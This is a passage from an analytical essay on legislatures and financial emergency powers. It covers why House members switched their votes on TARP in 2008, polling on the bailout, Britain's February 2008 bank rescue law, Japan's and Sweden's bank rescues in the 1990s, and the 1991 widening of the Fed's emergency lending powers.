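They also disagree about the members who switched from no to yes. Mian and colleagues find that members were more likely to switch if more of their constituents worked in finance, and that Democrats were more likely to switch if their districts had more mortgage defaults. Donations had no clear effect. The share of constituents working in finance did not reliably predict votes on 29 September but did on 3 October. The economists think this changed because the fall in share prices frightened voters with money in the markets, who then pressed their representatives.

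Ramírez, by contrast, finds that donations made switching more likely for all but the most powerful fifth of members. He singles out donations from the American Bankers Association, which mostly represents small and medium-sized banks. The association had lobbied hard for the higher limit on deposit insurance that the Senate added on 1 October, and the shares of such banks did better than the market that day. His result supports the view that concessions won votes, while the finding about finance workers points to damage. A banker might have made both points in one phone call, telling a member about frightened depositors and the new insurance limit.

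### What the public thought

Members of Congress reported that calls and emails ran heavily against the bill. But in NPR's *New Poll Looks at Election, Palin, Bailout* (2008), Andrew Kohut, the director of the Pew Research Center, denied that Americans were "dead set" against the bill and said the public was divided.

Much depended on the question. *Business Issues in the News*, a collection of polls, gives the exact wording of several from that month:

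| What pollsters asked about | Pollster and dates | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Potentially investing billions" to keep financial institutions and markets secure | Pew, 19–22 September | 57% | 30% |
| Using "taxpayers' dollars to rescue ailing private financial firms" | Los Angeles Times/Bloomberg, 19–22 September | 31% | 55% |
| Providing money to help financial institutions "get out of their financial crisis" | CBS/New York Times, 21–24 September | 42% | 46% |
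| $700 billion for firms that had lost money on "extensive bad investments" | CBS/New York Times, 22–24 September | 16% | 38% |
| $700 billion, with one argument for the plan and one against | ABC/Washington Post, 29 September | 45% | 47% |

The first two polls took place over the same four days, yet support differed by 26 points. Time's *America says bring on the bailout* raised the possibility that Pew would have found less support if it had mentioned $700 billion instead of "billions". In the fourth poll, 42% answered that they did not know enough to say, an option the other polls did not offer.

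In a Gallup poll of 24 September, 22% of Americans wanted Congress to pass a plan like the administration's, while 56% wanted it to pass something different. The Los Angeles Times' *Masses aren’t buying bailout* reported the poll as showing that more than 75% wanted Congress to approve the bailout. Bet On It's *Public Opinion and the Bail-Out* points out that this misleading total combined the two answers.

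The difference between the polls and the phone calls is easier to explain if opponents felt more strongly than supporters, since people who mildly favour a bank rescue seldom call their congressman about it. In the ABC poll, 27% strongly opposed the plan and 17% strongly supported it.

Public support had been falling before the House voted. The Pew Research Center's *Small Plurality Backs Bailout Plan* (2008) reports that support was down to 45%, with 38% opposed, when Pew repeated its question on 27–29 September. Asking half of the sample about "committing" billions instead of "investing" them made no difference. In the same report, 61% of Americans said the plan made them angry.

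Support for the rescue did not surge after the market fell on 29 September. *Economic Bailout* (Rosentiel, 2008) reports that Pew called some of the same people again on 3–5 October and found 42% in favour and 39% against. The totals had hardly changed, but 37% of these people had changed their answer within a week. Republicans and independents had turned against the plan, and the share who thought Congress had been too hasty had risen from 22% to 39%. A Gallup poll on the same days, which again used a different question, found that 50% called the law's passage a good thing and 41% a bad thing.

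So the members who switched were not following a general change in public opinion. They may have been responding to particular groups, such as local employers or people with retirement savings, or to their own alarm.

### What the estimates suggest about a vote in the spring

All these studies compare members who voted on EESA after Lehman's failure. They can estimate why one member was more likely to vote yes than another, but not how much the failure raised everyone's chance of voting yes, because any effect that all members shared is included in the equations' constant term. The vote on 3 October does not solve this problem, since both the bill and the markets had changed by then.

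Ideology, past donations and the share of constituents working in finance were almost the same in April as in September. Mortgage defaults were probably lower in April, but they had no clear effect on the bank vote. The studies therefore give no reason to expect a very different result in the spring, except that the crash had not yet happened and the election was further away.

The table below takes the House vote on 29 September as a rough starting point and adds the 10 votes that members in close races might have supplied if the election had been further away. It then supposes that help for homeowners had won over some of the Democrats who voted no. The shares of Democrats won over are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that this help would not have driven away any Republicans. A majority required 217 votes.

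| Assumption | Yes votes before removing the effect of the crash | Votes the bill could lose and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same vote as on 29 September | 205 | None, already 12 short |
| Members in close races vote like their safer colleagues | 215 | None, still 2 short |
| The same, and a quarter of the remaining Democratic opponents join | 237 | 20 |
| The same, but half of them join | 259 | 42 |

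Even in the last case, the bill would have failed if about a fifth of the 205 original supporters had voted yes only because of the crash. That seems quite likely, because many members said they were voting out of fear and even the supporters sounded reluctant.

Polls from the spring suggest that help for homeowners would have been essential. In *Six in 10 Oppose Wall Street Bailouts*, Jacobe reports a Gallup poll from late March, less than two weeks after the rescue of Bear Stearns. Six in ten Americans opposed government efforts to keep big Wall Street firms from failing, as did 57% of Democrats. But Americans favoured helping people who could not pay their mortgages by 56% to 42%, and Democrats by 71% to 27%.

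Opposition to the banks may not have been deep. In April, the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic voters warm to bailouts* reported that likely voters in Pennsylvania's Democratic primary were almost evenly split on the Bear Stearns rescue, with 35% calling it a good thing, 32% a bad thing and 33% unsure. The Pew Research Center's *57% of Public Favors Wall Street Bailout* (2008) shows that only 21% of Americans followed the Bear Stearns story very closely in March, while 49% followed the turmoil on Wall Street that closely in September.

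A $500 billion bank rescue would probably have failed in the spring, even with generous help for homeowners attached. The request would have drawn public attention within a day, and voters would have heard about the price before they had seen much of the danger. A yes vote might have been safer on a bill that drew less attention, because fewer angry constituents would have called. The studies are much less useful for judging a smaller fund, or one that the Treasury promised to hold in reserve, because the House never voted on either for the banks.

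## Did Britain obtain its rescue powers earlier?

On 29 September 2008, the day the House of Representatives rejected TARP, the British Treasury took over Bradford & Bingley, a mortgage bank. It signed the takeover order, sent it to Parliament and brought it into force on the same day. It could do this because Parliament had passed a general law on failing banks on 21 February, nearly seven months before Lehman's bankruptcy.

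Britain is therefore the best available test of whether a legislature would grant rescue powers before the worst of the panic. But Parliament passed the law after a run on one bank, and the ministers who wanted it controlled the House of Commons.

### The run on Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, relied heavily on borrowing from wholesale markets and ran short of money when those markets froze in August 2007. In September it asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. When the news came out, depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings, and they stopped only after the government promised to guarantee their deposits.

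The FDIC could have closed a bank like this over a weekend and moved its deposits elsewhere. Britain had no such procedure, and a failing bank went through the same insolvency process as any other company. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* criticized the authorities for not planning the guarantee in advance. It recommended a special regime for failing banks to keep insured deposits safe and accessible.

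The government spent the next five months looking for a private buyer. By February it had two offers but decided that both would leave taxpayers with much of the risk and the buyers with most of the gain. On 18 February Alistair Darling, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), told Parliament that he would nationalize the bank.

### What the February Act allowed

The *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* gave the Treasury these powers over banks and building societies (mortgage lenders that their customers own):

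- It could take a bank's shares without the owners' consent and transfer them to itself, the Bank of England or another company.
- It could move all or part of a bank's business, such as its deposits, to a public company or another bank.
- It could set aside other laws that stood in the way, and backdate some of its orders.
- It could spend public money on a bank it had taken over, and the Act set no limit on the amount.

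The Treasury could use the first two powers only if it thought there would otherwise be a serious threat to the financial system, or if it had already given the bank financial support and needed to protect the public interest. A transfer order took effect without a vote, although either House could annul it later. Shareholders would get compensation only for what their shares would have been worth without public support. The Treasury had one year to make a first order against any bank.

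Most of these powers were new only in Britain. HM Treasury's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) mention that the United States and Canada already had bridge banks. The Act gave British ministers roughly the powers the FDIC had held for years. It covered only deposit-takers, which left a gap much like the American one, so it would not have reached an investment bank like Lehman. TARP was a different power, so Parliament had not agreed in February to what Congress refused in September.

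### Three days in Parliament

The government introduced the bill on Tuesday 19 February, and the Commons passed it just after midnight. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, took it up on Wednesday, and it became law on Thursday.

The Conservatives, the main opposition party, disliked nationalization but had been willing to let a bill about Northern Rock through quickly. They objected because the 24-page bill covered every bank in the country. In the debate, recorded in Hansard (2008), Philip Hammond asked "Where's the fire?" He said there were no longer queues at Northern Rock and Parliament should not "casually hand over" a blanket power to nationalize banks. He argued that if ministers needed to take over another bank, they should come back and justify it. George Osborne, the party's economic spokesman, called the bill "a huge blank cheque", the same complaint that American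 senators would make about Paulson's request in July.

The Liberal Democrats, a smaller party, had proposed nationalizing Northern Rock months earlier and supported the bill. But they urged members to vote against its timetable, which they thought was absurd.

None of this made much difference to the votes, which UK Parliament's *Session 2007-08* (2008) records:

| Vote in the Commons, 19–20 February | With the government | Against |
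|---|---|---|
| One-day timetable | 291 | 223 |
| Principle of the bill | 367 | 164 |
| Keep the one-year limit instead of cutting it to one month | 302 | 222 |
| Keep building societies within the power to transfer a business | 351 | 169 |
| Final approval | 293 | 167 |

The government received at least 291 votes in every Commons division, against at most 223 for its opponents. On 21 February the Lords defeated the government three times. They voted by 154 to 142 to require independent audits, according to UK Parliament's *Banking (Special Provisions) Bill* (2008), and added clauses on freedom of information and competition. The Commons sent back its reasons for disagreeing that day, and the Act contains none of the three requirements.

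The vote on the time limit mattered most in practice, because if the Conservatives had won it, the Treasury's power would have expired in March 2008, six months before Bradford & Bingley needed rescuing.

### Why the law covered every bank

The reason Darling gave for writing a general law was parliamentary procedure, not an expectation of more failures. A bill that singled out one private company would have been a "hybrid" bill, which goes through a slower procedure because it affects particular private interests. He said this could take years. Peter Atkinson, another Conservative, asked why a short bill had been enough to nationalize Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, in 1971, and Darling admitted that he did not know what the rules had been then.

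Darling also said the government had "no intention at present" of using the bill on any other bank, according to UK Parliament's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008*. His colleague Lord Davies was a little franker in the Lords debate, also in Hansard. He described the powers as "additional scope for action, if it is needed", and called the clause on emergency loans to building societies "sensible contingency planning".

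The government probably had some thought of future trouble, but it asked Parliament for a power it needed that week rather than asking it to act on a forecast. A quirk of parliamentary procedure helped make that power general.

### Using the Act in the panic

The Treasury used the Act on four banks:

| Order took effect | Bank | What the Treasury did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2008 | Northern Rock | Took all the shares into public ownership |
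| 29 September 2008 | Bradford & Bingley | Took the shares and kept the mortgages; moved the savings and branches to Abbey, a bank owned by Santander of Spain |
| 7 October 2008 | Heritable, the British subsidiary of Iceland's Landsbanki | Moved the savings to ING Direct, a Dutch-owned bank; the rest went into insolvency |
| 8 October 2008 | Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, the British subsidiary of Iceland's Kaupthing | Moved the internet savings accounts to ING Direct; the rest went into insolvency |

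HM Treasury's *Bradford & Bingley plc Transfer of Securities and Property etc. Order 2008* (2008) relies on the first of the Act's two grounds, a serious threat to financial stability. The Commons was on its summer break until 6 October, so without the Act ministers would have had to recall it and pass an emergency bill while savers decided whether to withdraw their money.

The Act did not cover Icesave, an internet savings business with many British customers, because it applied only to firms incorporated in the United Kingdom and Icesave was a branch of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. The government promised to protect Icesave's savers and froze Landsbanki's British assets under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, which infuriated Iceland.

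*Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009), a report by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, credits the Act with letting the Treasury deal quickly with Bradford & Bingley and the Icelandic banks. It also says the Northern Rock affair helped the authorities prepare for other bank failures. By early 2008 they had listed the banks most at risk and drawn up outline plans for them, and by March they had begun a specific plan for HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender. The Treasury had about 20 people working on financial stability in February 2008 and almost 120 by May 2009. No retail depositor at a bank operating in Britain lost money.

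### Did the October recapitalization need a new law?

All four banks were small compared with the two that nearly failed in October. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS together had assets of about £3 trillion, more than twice Britain's annual output. The £110 billion that Hammond quoted for Northern Rock's liabilities was less than 4% of those assets.

On 8 October the government announced a programme for the whole banking system. It offered up to £50 billion of capital, according to Mondaq's *UK Government's Banking Support Measures*, and up to £250 billion of guarantees for new bank borrowing. Eight large institutions joined the capital scheme at the start, though most of them raised the money elsewhere. Five days later HM Treasury's *Statement on financial support* (2008) announced investments totalling £37 billion in RBS, HBOS and Lloyds TSB, which was taking over HBOS. The US Treasury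 announced its own purchases of bank shares the next day.

The British Treasury did not need the February Act to buy these shares. The Act let it seize existing shares by order, and its spending clause covered capital only for banks involved in such a transfer. RBS and the others instead issued new shares and sold them to the government by agreement. Parliament did not pass a new statute first either. A Banking Bill with clauses on "Treasury support for banks" had reached the Commons on 7 October, but it did not become law until February 2009.

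The purchases rested on an older and more general rule. British ministers can usually make contracts, including contracts to buy shares, without a specific statute, provided Parliament votes the money when it regularly approves government spending. The government had already relied on this rule when it guaranteed Northern Rock's depositors for five months before any Act covered the cost. The Treasury wrote in its notes that a department taking on such a liability "should consider" getting statutory cover, so doing so is good practice rather than a strict condition.

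The Anti-Deficiency Act denied the US Treasury any comparable freedom. This difference matters more than the February Act. British ministers already had the central power in TARP, to buy shares in banks that agreed to sell them.

The February Act may still have helped as a threat. A bank's directors could refuse the government's terms, but they knew the Treasury could take over the bank by order if the bank then endangered the financial system. Paulson had no such power when he pressed the nine American banks.

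This freedom also allowed ministers to keep support for the banks secret from Parliament. The Bank of England lent RBS and HBOS more than £60 billion at the peak, and the Treasury promised to cover losses on up to £18 billion of it. The Treasury should normally have told Parliament in advance, or at least told two committee chairmen in confidence, but it did neither because it thought the matter too sensitive. Accountancy Age's *Government's £850bn price banking tag* (2009) reported that when the facts came out a year later, one of those who should have been told accused the government of choosing to "play fast and loose with Parliamentary rules". TARP's reporting rules gave the US Treasury much less room for secrecy.

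### The permanent law

Ministers had always described the February Act as a stopgap. They published a first discussion paper on bank failures in October 2007, a month after the run, and consulted on detailed proposals in January and July 2008. The Banking Bill followed in October. According to CMS's *The Banking Act 2009* (2009), a law firm's summary, it became law on 12 February 2009 and its main provisions took effect on 21 February, just as the temporary powers ran out.

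The *Banking Act 2009* lets the authorities sell a failing bank to a private buyer, move its business to a bridge bank, or take it into temporary public ownership. It also lets the Treasury make emergency loans and report the amounts to Parliament without naming the banks. The Treasury can delay or omit the report if it thinks the public interest requires it. For investment banks, the Act only lets the government write special insolvency rules later.

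In March 2023 the Bank of England used this regime to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC over a weekend. In a 2025 debate, the government said the sale had shown that the regime worked, but that it wanted more flexibility for small banks (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading*, 2025).

The permanent law took 17 months from the run on Northern Rock, even though the government had a reliable majority in the Commons. This supports Barney Frank's view in July 2008 that the United States could not write a proper system for closing large firms by the autumn. But Britain first passed a temporary law in three days, and its expiry date set a deadline for the permanent one.

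### The early failure and the parliamentary majority

Britain differed from the United States in early 2008 in that its ordinary savers had taken part in a bank run and its government had a majority in the legislature. The American laws of that year help to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | British Act, February | HERA, July | TARP, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from request to law | 3 days | 17 days | 15 days |
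| What had already happened | A run on one mortgage bank | Bear Stearns had nearly failed; the two companies' shares had collapsed | Lehman's bankruptcy and a run on money market funds |
| Firms covered | All British banks and building societies | Two named companies | Financial firms generally |
| Did the government control the legislature? | Yes | No | No |

The British government introduced the bill because Northern Rock had failed and ministers had to decide what to do with it. The government's parliamentary majority does not explain the timing, since it had the same majority before the run on the bank and did not use it to pass a law on failing banks. Even after the run, it waited five months, until no acceptable private offers were left.

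Bear Stearns was much larger than Northern Rock, but it did not force Congress to make a similar decision. JPMorgan bought it within days, using a loan that the Fed could make on its own authority. Northern Rock, by contrast, stayed in the newspapers and depended on public money all winter. The Fed's quicker rescue may have made legislation less likely because it left Congress with nothing it had to decide.

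The government's majority does explain why the British law covered every bank and lasted a year. The Conservatives were prepared to let through a bill about Northern Rock, and Congress passed HERA for two named companies, so both legislatures could apparently accept a power aimed at particular firms in obvious trouble. Extending it as far as Britain did required a government that could outvote its critics. President Bush had no such majority, because Democrats controlled Congress and most House Republicans opposed his rescue.

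The British case is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that Congress would not have acted. British MPs granted a broad emergency power after a limited failure, but most of them belonged to the party that asked for it, so their vote is a poor guide to how Congress would have treated a request from Paulson.

Britain's delay gives some reason to doubt the officials' claim. If Congress was the main obstacle to an earlier rescue, a government without that obstacle might have been expected to act sooner. British ministers could have offered to buy bank shares in the spring of 2008. Instead, the Bank of England opened a scheme in April that let banks swap mortgage securities for government debt for up to three years, which eased their shortage of cash but gave them no capital. The authorities began planning support for the whole system only in late September, after Lehman had failed.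 At the start of October, days before RBS needed rescuing, internal Treasury papers still suggested that the bank's capital position was reasonably strong.

Paulson's staff assumed in their April memo that American banks were short of capital, so they might have acted earlier than the British if the law had let them. But Paulson disliked public ownership and the US Treasury expected the economy to recover, so an American government with British powers could easily have waited too.

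Congress did delay the American rescue once the panic began. The British plan took about two weeks from the first preparations to the announcement, while the American plan took 26 days, largely because the US Treasury had to wait for Congress before it could design its programme in earnest.

Although the American system of government is different, Washington could have copied the British method after Bear Stearns. A one-year law could have extended the FDIC's existing procedures to investment banks while Congress worked on a permanent version. Such a law would not have supplied capital to the rest of the system, and it might have failed. But it would have answered Frank's worry about rushing a permanent reform, and the British had drafted something of the kind in 24 pages that February.

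## How often have legislatures granted financial emergency powers before a crisis?

Nobody seems to have counted how often legislatures grant emergency powers before a financial crisis. Researchers have counted major financial laws of every kind, but they disagree about how many of those laws needed a crisis to pass. Individual cases are better evidence on emergency powers. Japan and Sweden both waited for serious bank failures in the 1990s before committing large sums to their banks. But in 1991, almost unnoticed, Congress widened the clause that the Fed used to rescue Bear Stearns in 2008.

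### Do major financial laws follow crises?

In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes the best-known argument that major American financial laws are "invariably crisis driven". She argues that Congress passes them when it knows little about what has gone wrong, adopts ready-made solutions that often fit badly, and then finds the results hard to repeal.

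The explanation is mostly electoral. Romano points out in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that voters and the press demand action in a crisis, and legislators seeking re-election find it easier to explain doing something than doing nothing. In quiet times, they gain little from working on bank failures that may never happen.

Ten years later Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the idea on 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010, from a list kept by the FDIC. She used three crises that economists generally recognize: 1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of these crises or within two years after the crisis ended. The year counts in this table follow from her regression results.

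| | Crisis periods | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the sample | 21 | 63 |
| Important banking laws | 10 | 15 |
| Years with at least one such law | 10 (48%) | 12 (19%) |
| Average number of restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must" | 1,220 | 339 |
| Average score for power delegated to agencies (highest possible 1) | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Congress was therefore about two and a half times as likely to pass an important banking law in a crisis year as in any other year, and the crisis laws imposed many more rules. Romano also finds that the ten crisis laws are bunched in time more closely than would be at all likely by chance. But she defined them as laws passed within three short periods, so they would be bunched whatever Congress's reasons for passing them.

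By her own count, 15 of the 25 laws passed outside a crisis. This is consistent with the version of the iron law she defends in 2024, which is that Congress always legislates in response to a financial crisis, but the timing of other financial laws is unpredictable.

The classification is also too coarse to test the officials' claim, because a crisis period starts years before its worst moment. If Congress had passed a bank rescue in the spring of 2008, which the officials say was impossible, the law would have counted as crisis-driven.

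Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, chose their laws differently, ranking statutes by how often other sources cite them. They found that major securities laws mostly followed crises, but that the pattern was far weaker for banking laws. They conclude that reformers would be unwise to wait for a crisis before proposing changes to the banking system. Romano rejects their list as unsuitable for testing the iron law, so part of the disagreement is about which laws to count.

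History gives some support to both sides, because Congress changed banking law in 1956 and 1999 without a crisis, but neither law gave the government money or power for an emergency. The 1956 law, passed in a quiet year for banks, put companies that owned several banks under the Fed's supervision, largely because one of them, Transamerica, had grown so large. The 1999 law let banks, insurers and securities firms combine, a year and a half after Citicorp and Travelers had announced a merger that depended on such a change.

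A crisis does not guarantee a quick response either. Almost 600 American savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages, had failed by 1986, and nearly 1,000 of the survivors were insolvent or close to it. Closing the insolvent ones in 1985 would have cost about $15 billion. Congress did not pay for a full clean-up until 1989, when the taxpayers' share came to more than $160 billion. The associations had branches in every congressional district, donated generously to both parties and did not want the government to close them. Neither candidate emphasized the problem in the 1988 presidential campaign. After the election, the new president, George H. W. Bush, sent Congress a bill within weeks, and the House passed it by 320 votes to 97.

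Congress waited even after hundreds of lenders had visibly failed, because the people who would lose from a law had more influence than the taxpayers who would benefit. The officials' claim leaves out this kind of obstacle.

### Japan

Japanese share and land prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s and left banks with enormous bad loans. In August 1992 the prime minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, suggested that public money might be needed. Business leaders, finance ministry officials and the banks opposed the idea, and he dropped it. Officials hoped that land prices would recover.

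The first large political fight came in 1996 over seven Japanese housing lenders known as the *jusen*. Banks had founded them, and farm cooperatives had lent heavily to them. The lenders' losses came to about ¥6.4 trillion, and the government asked parliament for ¥685 billion to cover roughly a tenth of that. Voters were furious, and opposition members blocked the entrance to the budget committee's room for three weeks. Parliament eventually approved the money, but for the next year and a half few politicians would talk about spending more on banks.

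Then four financial firms failed in November 1997, starting with Sanyo Securities, a medium-sized broker. Hokkaido Takushoku, a big commercial bank, failed two weeks later, followed by Yamaichi, one of the four largest brokers, and a small regional bank. Within three months parliament had authorized more than 40 times the sum that had caused the uproar in 1996.

| Law | Public money authorized | What had already happened |
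|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | ¥685 billion | Seven housing lenders had collapsed |
| February 1998 | ¥30 trillion, including ¥13 trillion for bank capital | Four firms had failed in one month |
| October 1998 | ¥60 trillion, including ¥25 trillion for bank capital | Long-Term Credit Bank was close to failure and the ruling party had lost an election |

Japan's first injection of capital, in March 1998, failed. The government put only about ¥1.8 trillion into 21 banks, partly because no large bank wanted to look weaker than the others by asking for more. Paulson would face the same problem with the nine American banks. A second round a year later put about ¥7.5 trillion into 15 banks and did more to calm the markets.

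Japan is the best foreign evidence for the officials' claim. Miyazawa raised the subject without success five years before the panic, and the large sums came only after large firms had failed. But in 1992 the banks' opposition mattered as well as the politicians'. The *jusen* affair shows how a small rescue can make a larger one harder. Voters saw the ¥685 billion as a gift to careless lenders, which is roughly how many Americans saw the Fed's loan for Bear Stearns.

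### Sweden

Sweden had a similar property crash but acted sooner. By the autumn of 1991 two of its big banks were in serious trouble, and the state put new capital into one of them, Nordbanken, which it already largely owned. On 9 September 1992 the parent company of a third, Gota Bank, went bankrupt. Sweden was also defending its currency, and a week later the central bank briefly raised its overnight interest rate to 500%.

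On 24 September the government announced that the state would make sure all Swedish banks paid their creditors in full. It made no such promise to shareholders. The prime minister, Carl Bildt, led a centre-right coalition without a majority in parliament, so the guarantee would have had little credibility if the opposition had rejected it. The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, supported it from the start. Parliament approved the arrangement in December by a large majority and set no limit on the sum. A new agency then examined the banks and decided which to support. The state spent about 65 billion kronor, around 4% of a year's national output, and later recovered much of it.

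Sweden granted this power during a crisis, after its banks had been losing money heavily for more than a year. Ministers could announce the guarantee three months before the law passed because the agreement between the parties had already shown creditors that the votes were there. Paulson announced his request while the votes were still uncertain, and markets fell when the House turned it down.

American party leaders could not easily have copied this. Swedish party leaders can usually count on their members to vote as agreed, but the House rejected the rescue on 29 September 2008 even though the leaders of both parties there and both presidential candidates supported it.

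### The sentence that Congress added in 1991

Congress added Section 13(3) itself in response to a crisis, at the height of the Depression in 1932. Sastry concludes in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (2018) that the section's framers wanted the Fed to be able to lend directly to ordinary businesses. The Fed could accept only collateral that came from "actual commercial transactions", such as a customer's promise to pay for goods. According to an account quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Goldman Sachs's Lobbying Efforts* (2011), an investment bank might have had nothing to offer the Fed in a panic, because most of what it owned was investment securities, which did not qualify.

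Executives at Goldman Sachs saw the danger and suggested dropping the requirement. Other Wall Street firms asked for the change too, according to WhoWhatWhy's *Moral Hazard, Fed Style*. Christopher Dodd, who would chair the Senate Banking Committee in 2008, put the wording into a bill about the FDIC.

On the day before Thanksgiving in 1991, the Senate voted for a change that, for the first time, let the Fed lend to Wall Street in a crisis. Appelbaum and Irwin (2009), in *Congress's Afterthought, Wall Street's Trillion Dollars*, describe the change as a single obscure sentence. The final debate, which opened with a reminder that senators had planes to catch, included the only public explanation of it.

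Several things made this possible:

- The provision authorized no spending. The Fed might never use it, so nobody had to defend a price.
- Congress badly wanted the rest of the bill, because bank failures had drained the deposit insurance fund. A member who disliked one technical sentence had little reason to hold it up.
- The firms that would benefit knew exactly what they wanted. Taxpayers, who might one day bear a loss, did not know that the question existed.
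- The stock market crash of 1987 and the failures of savings and loan associations had left senators with some idea of what a financial emergency looked like.

The same law created both the least-cost rule for failed banks and the systemic risk exception to it. Congress introduced the rule because it was angry about the cost of protecting large depositors, so members could vote for the exception as part of a law that restricted bailouts.

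By Romano's dates, 1991 falls within a crisis, and the bill was a response to failed banks and savings institutions. But a shortage of acceptable collateral at investment banks had not caused those failures. On that point, Congress was preparing for a different emergency, long before anyone needed the power.

The example shows that Congress sometimes grants emergency powers in advance. It is much weaker evidence that Congress would have approved the Treasury's April 2008 plan, because a $500 billion provision could not have passed unnoticed. A power to lend against securities also leaves the hard decisions about how much to lend, and to whom, for later.

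### Do legislatures hand over power once a crisis begins?

Posner and Vermeule, the law professors who compared 2008 with the attacks of 11 September 2001, have a general theory of why legislatures act late. As Skeel describes it in *Institutional Choice in an Economic Crisis*, legislators have neither the motive nor the information to provide for a crisis before it starts. Once it has started, they cannot manage it themselves, so they hand broad powers to the executive. Courts usually get involved too late to change much and have good reasons to defer, so in the end only public opinion restrains the executive.

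Some events in 2008 fit this well. Bear Stearns shareholders sued to stop the company's sale to JPMorgan, the terms of which Skeel thinks clearly broke Delaware law. The Delaware judge declined to decide the case and left it to a New York court. Congress approved the central power of TARP within 15 days of the request.

Romano suggests that legislators may also delegate so that they can take credit if a policy works and blame the agency if it fails. A member who votes to let the Treasury secretary buy whatever he thinks necessary has not personally chosen to rescue any bank.

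Skeel accepts that the executive dominates the early part of a crisis but thinks Posner and Vermeule underestimate how much the law constrains it. Paulson went to Congress twice in 2008 because he needed powers he did not have. Posner and Vermeule attribute this to the weakness of an unpopular president near the end of his term. Skeel doubts this because Franklin Roosevelt, who was very popular in 1933, also kept going to Congress for new laws. Officials who stretch the law may also face consequences later, as the Fed did when Congress restricted its emergency lending in 2010.

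It is also unclear how public opinion would restrain anyone. Many Americans strongly opposed the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG, but both went ahead. Public anger had much more effect on the House in September, when members had to vote and most of them faced an election.

The car industry fits the theory least well. In late 2008, during the worst slump in decades, Congress turned down a rescue for the American carmakers. The Bush administration then lent Chrysler and General Motors $17 billion from TARP, although Paulson had told Congress a few weeks earlier that the fund was meant for the financial system. Posner and Vermeule can point out that the executive easily got round the refusal. But Congress did refuse despite the slump, so visible damage does not guarantee that a legislature will grant a new power, and a legislature may also grant one without it.

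Romano's delegation scores are the closest thing to a statistical test. Crisis laws scored nearly twice as high as the others, as the theory predicts, but with only 20 laws the difference could easily be due to chance. The scores also cover every kind of delegated authority, most of it for writing rules, so they are weak evidence about power to spend money in an emergency.

### What the early grants had in common

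The table puts these cases beside Britain's February Act, HERA and TARP, roughly in order of how much damage had occurred.

| Law | Damage by then | What the government could do | What helped it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1991 | A past stock market crash; failures of banks and savings institutions | Lend to investment banks against securities | One sentence in a bill that Congress needed |
| Britain, February 2008 | A run on one mortgage bank | Take over any failing bank or building society | A government majority and a bank waiting for a decision |
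| US, July 2008 (HERA) | Bear Stearns nearly failed; two companies' shares collapsed | Put unlimited money into those two companies | A housing bill already close to passing |
| Sweden, December 1992 | Over a year of heavy losses at several large banks | Support every bank, without a limit | Agreement with the main opposition party |
| Japan, February 1998 | Four failures in a month | Spend ¥30 trillion on depositors and bank capital | Alarm at the failures |
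| US, October 2008 (TARP) | Lehman's bankruptcy and a run on money market funds | Spend $700 billion on almost any financial asset | Falling markets and added concessions |

The powers granted early were narrower, covering loans, failing deposit-takers, or two named companies. None of these legislatures gave its government a large fund to recapitalize the whole banking system before big banks were visibly in trouble. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and a law passed in all six. There are few records of requests that a committee chairman quietly discouraged or that officials never made.

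A small failure seems to help a legislature grant emergency powers before a larger crisis if it forces the legislature to make a decision, as Northern Rock did but Bear Stearns did not. It can also make this harder if the public comes to see the first rescue as a reward for recklessness, as happened in the *jusen* affair. The savings and loan failures had neither effect for years, because the industry preferred delay.

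A request that costs little also tends to draw little attention, but an official who relies on these advantages can't ask for much. The power the Fed received in 1991 came with no stated cost, and Paulson's July 2008 request was easier to support because he said he hoped never to spend the money. A large fund meant for immediate use is expensive and draws attention.

Attaching an emergency power to a bill that is already advancing saves time and gives members other reasons to vote yes. This worked in 1991 and again in July 2008. But a suitable bill has to be available, which is a matter of luck, and the addition can't be so controversial that it causes the bill to fail.

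Agreement between the parties is the only one of these conditions that helped secure a power as broad as TARP's, and in Sweden it came after the banks had suffered heavy losses. Such agreement may be easier to reach in private, before the public has taken sides. Paulson and Bernanke's conversations with Barney Frank in the spring of 2008 were the obvious place to start seeking it.

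## Is it better to hold emergency powers in advance or to grant them during a crisis?

Congress granted the emergency powers in TARP during a panic. The alternative is standing authority, an emergency power already in law when a crisis begins. Officials with standing authority can act faster and do not have to frighten the public to get it. But banks may take more risks if they know a rescue fund is available, and voters have no say over any particular rescue. In 2010 Congress gave officials more power to close failing firms and less power to save them. The pandemic in March 2020 and the failure of two banks in March 2023 tested the new rules.

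### The case for standing authority

Alvarez and colleagues, the government's chief crisis lawyers, say that a power granted during a crisis typically comes too late, and that officials get better results at lower cost if they already have it. In the 15 days Congress spent on TARP, Washington Mutual failed and the FDIC had to arrange a sale of Wachovia.

Asking for emergency powers during a crisis may also make the crisis worse. Gordon and Muller (2010), in *Avoiding Eight-Alarm Fires in the Political Economy of Systemic Risk Management*, compare the financial crisis to a fire, with more alarms meaning a bigger fire. Depression-era laws had equipped the government for a four-alarm fire, but Lehman's bankruptcy was a six-alarm fire. Officials then had to scare the whole country to persuade Congress, which made it an eight-alarm fire.

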